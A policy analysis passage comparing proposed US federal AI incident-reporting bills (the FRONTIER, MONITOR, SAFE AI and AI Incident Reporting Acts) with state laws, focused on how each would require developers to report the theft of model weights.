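Several bills in Congress would require developers to report incidents to the federal government, but none had become law by early December 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first of the year's proposals, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, in the House in June. It would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* describes a seven-day deadline for reporting security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. The theft of model weights is a security breach in any ordinary sense of the term.

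The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors, counted the theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines such an incident in nearly the same terms as the three state laws but omits the seven words about death or injury. The omission was probably deliberate, because the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), lists unauthorised access to weights and their exfiltration with no further condition, and the bill also dropped the injury condition for loss of control.

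The developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. It would report confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

The bill would also close the gap in the states' 24-hour rule. Under the July text, the theft counts as an incident as soon as it happens, so a developer that learned of a planned attack using its stolen model would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

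Fines would reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. A developer that hid a theft for 100 days after the deadline could face up to $100 million, compared with $1 million in California. Unlike the state penalties, these fines would also apply to companies with little or no revenue.

The July text still had weaknesses. It made no exception to "unauthorized access" for minor lapses by employees, so the bill would produce some of the false alarms that critics fear. It covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, although Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the report would need to give little more than the date and the reason the incident qualifies, unless later regulations require more,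 and that the agency would have no power to demand documents, so an official who received a vague notice of a theft could only ask for more.

According to the same commentary, the July version would have displaced the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. For theft, that would have been an improvement, because a duty to report every theft would have replaced three duties that apply only after an injury. But the bill had no clause linking the displacement of the state rules to the survival of the federal duty. If a court had struck down the federal duty, the state rules would have stayed displaced, and a developer might not have had to report a theft even after a death.

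Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, and finds that none of the three would displace stronger state laws. If the revised bill keeps the July definition of an incident, a developer would have to report a theft to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and would owe the states a separate report only if someone was later injured. California could avoid that duplication by designating the federal rule as equivalent.

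The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. Their comparison does not describe any duty to report incidents under the Act. The regulator could perhaps make prompt notice of a theft a condition of approval, but that condition would come too late for a model stolen during training.

The SAFE AI Act would require incident reporting. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, its sponsors, announced an outline on November 19. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention stolen weights or give a deadline for reports. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so California could still require more.

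Under the SAFE draft, the government might learn of some thefts without a report from the company, because its evaluators would work inside AI developers to test models before internal or external use. An evaluator who works there every day would have a fair chance of noticing the security team rebuilding the servers that hold the weights. But Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.
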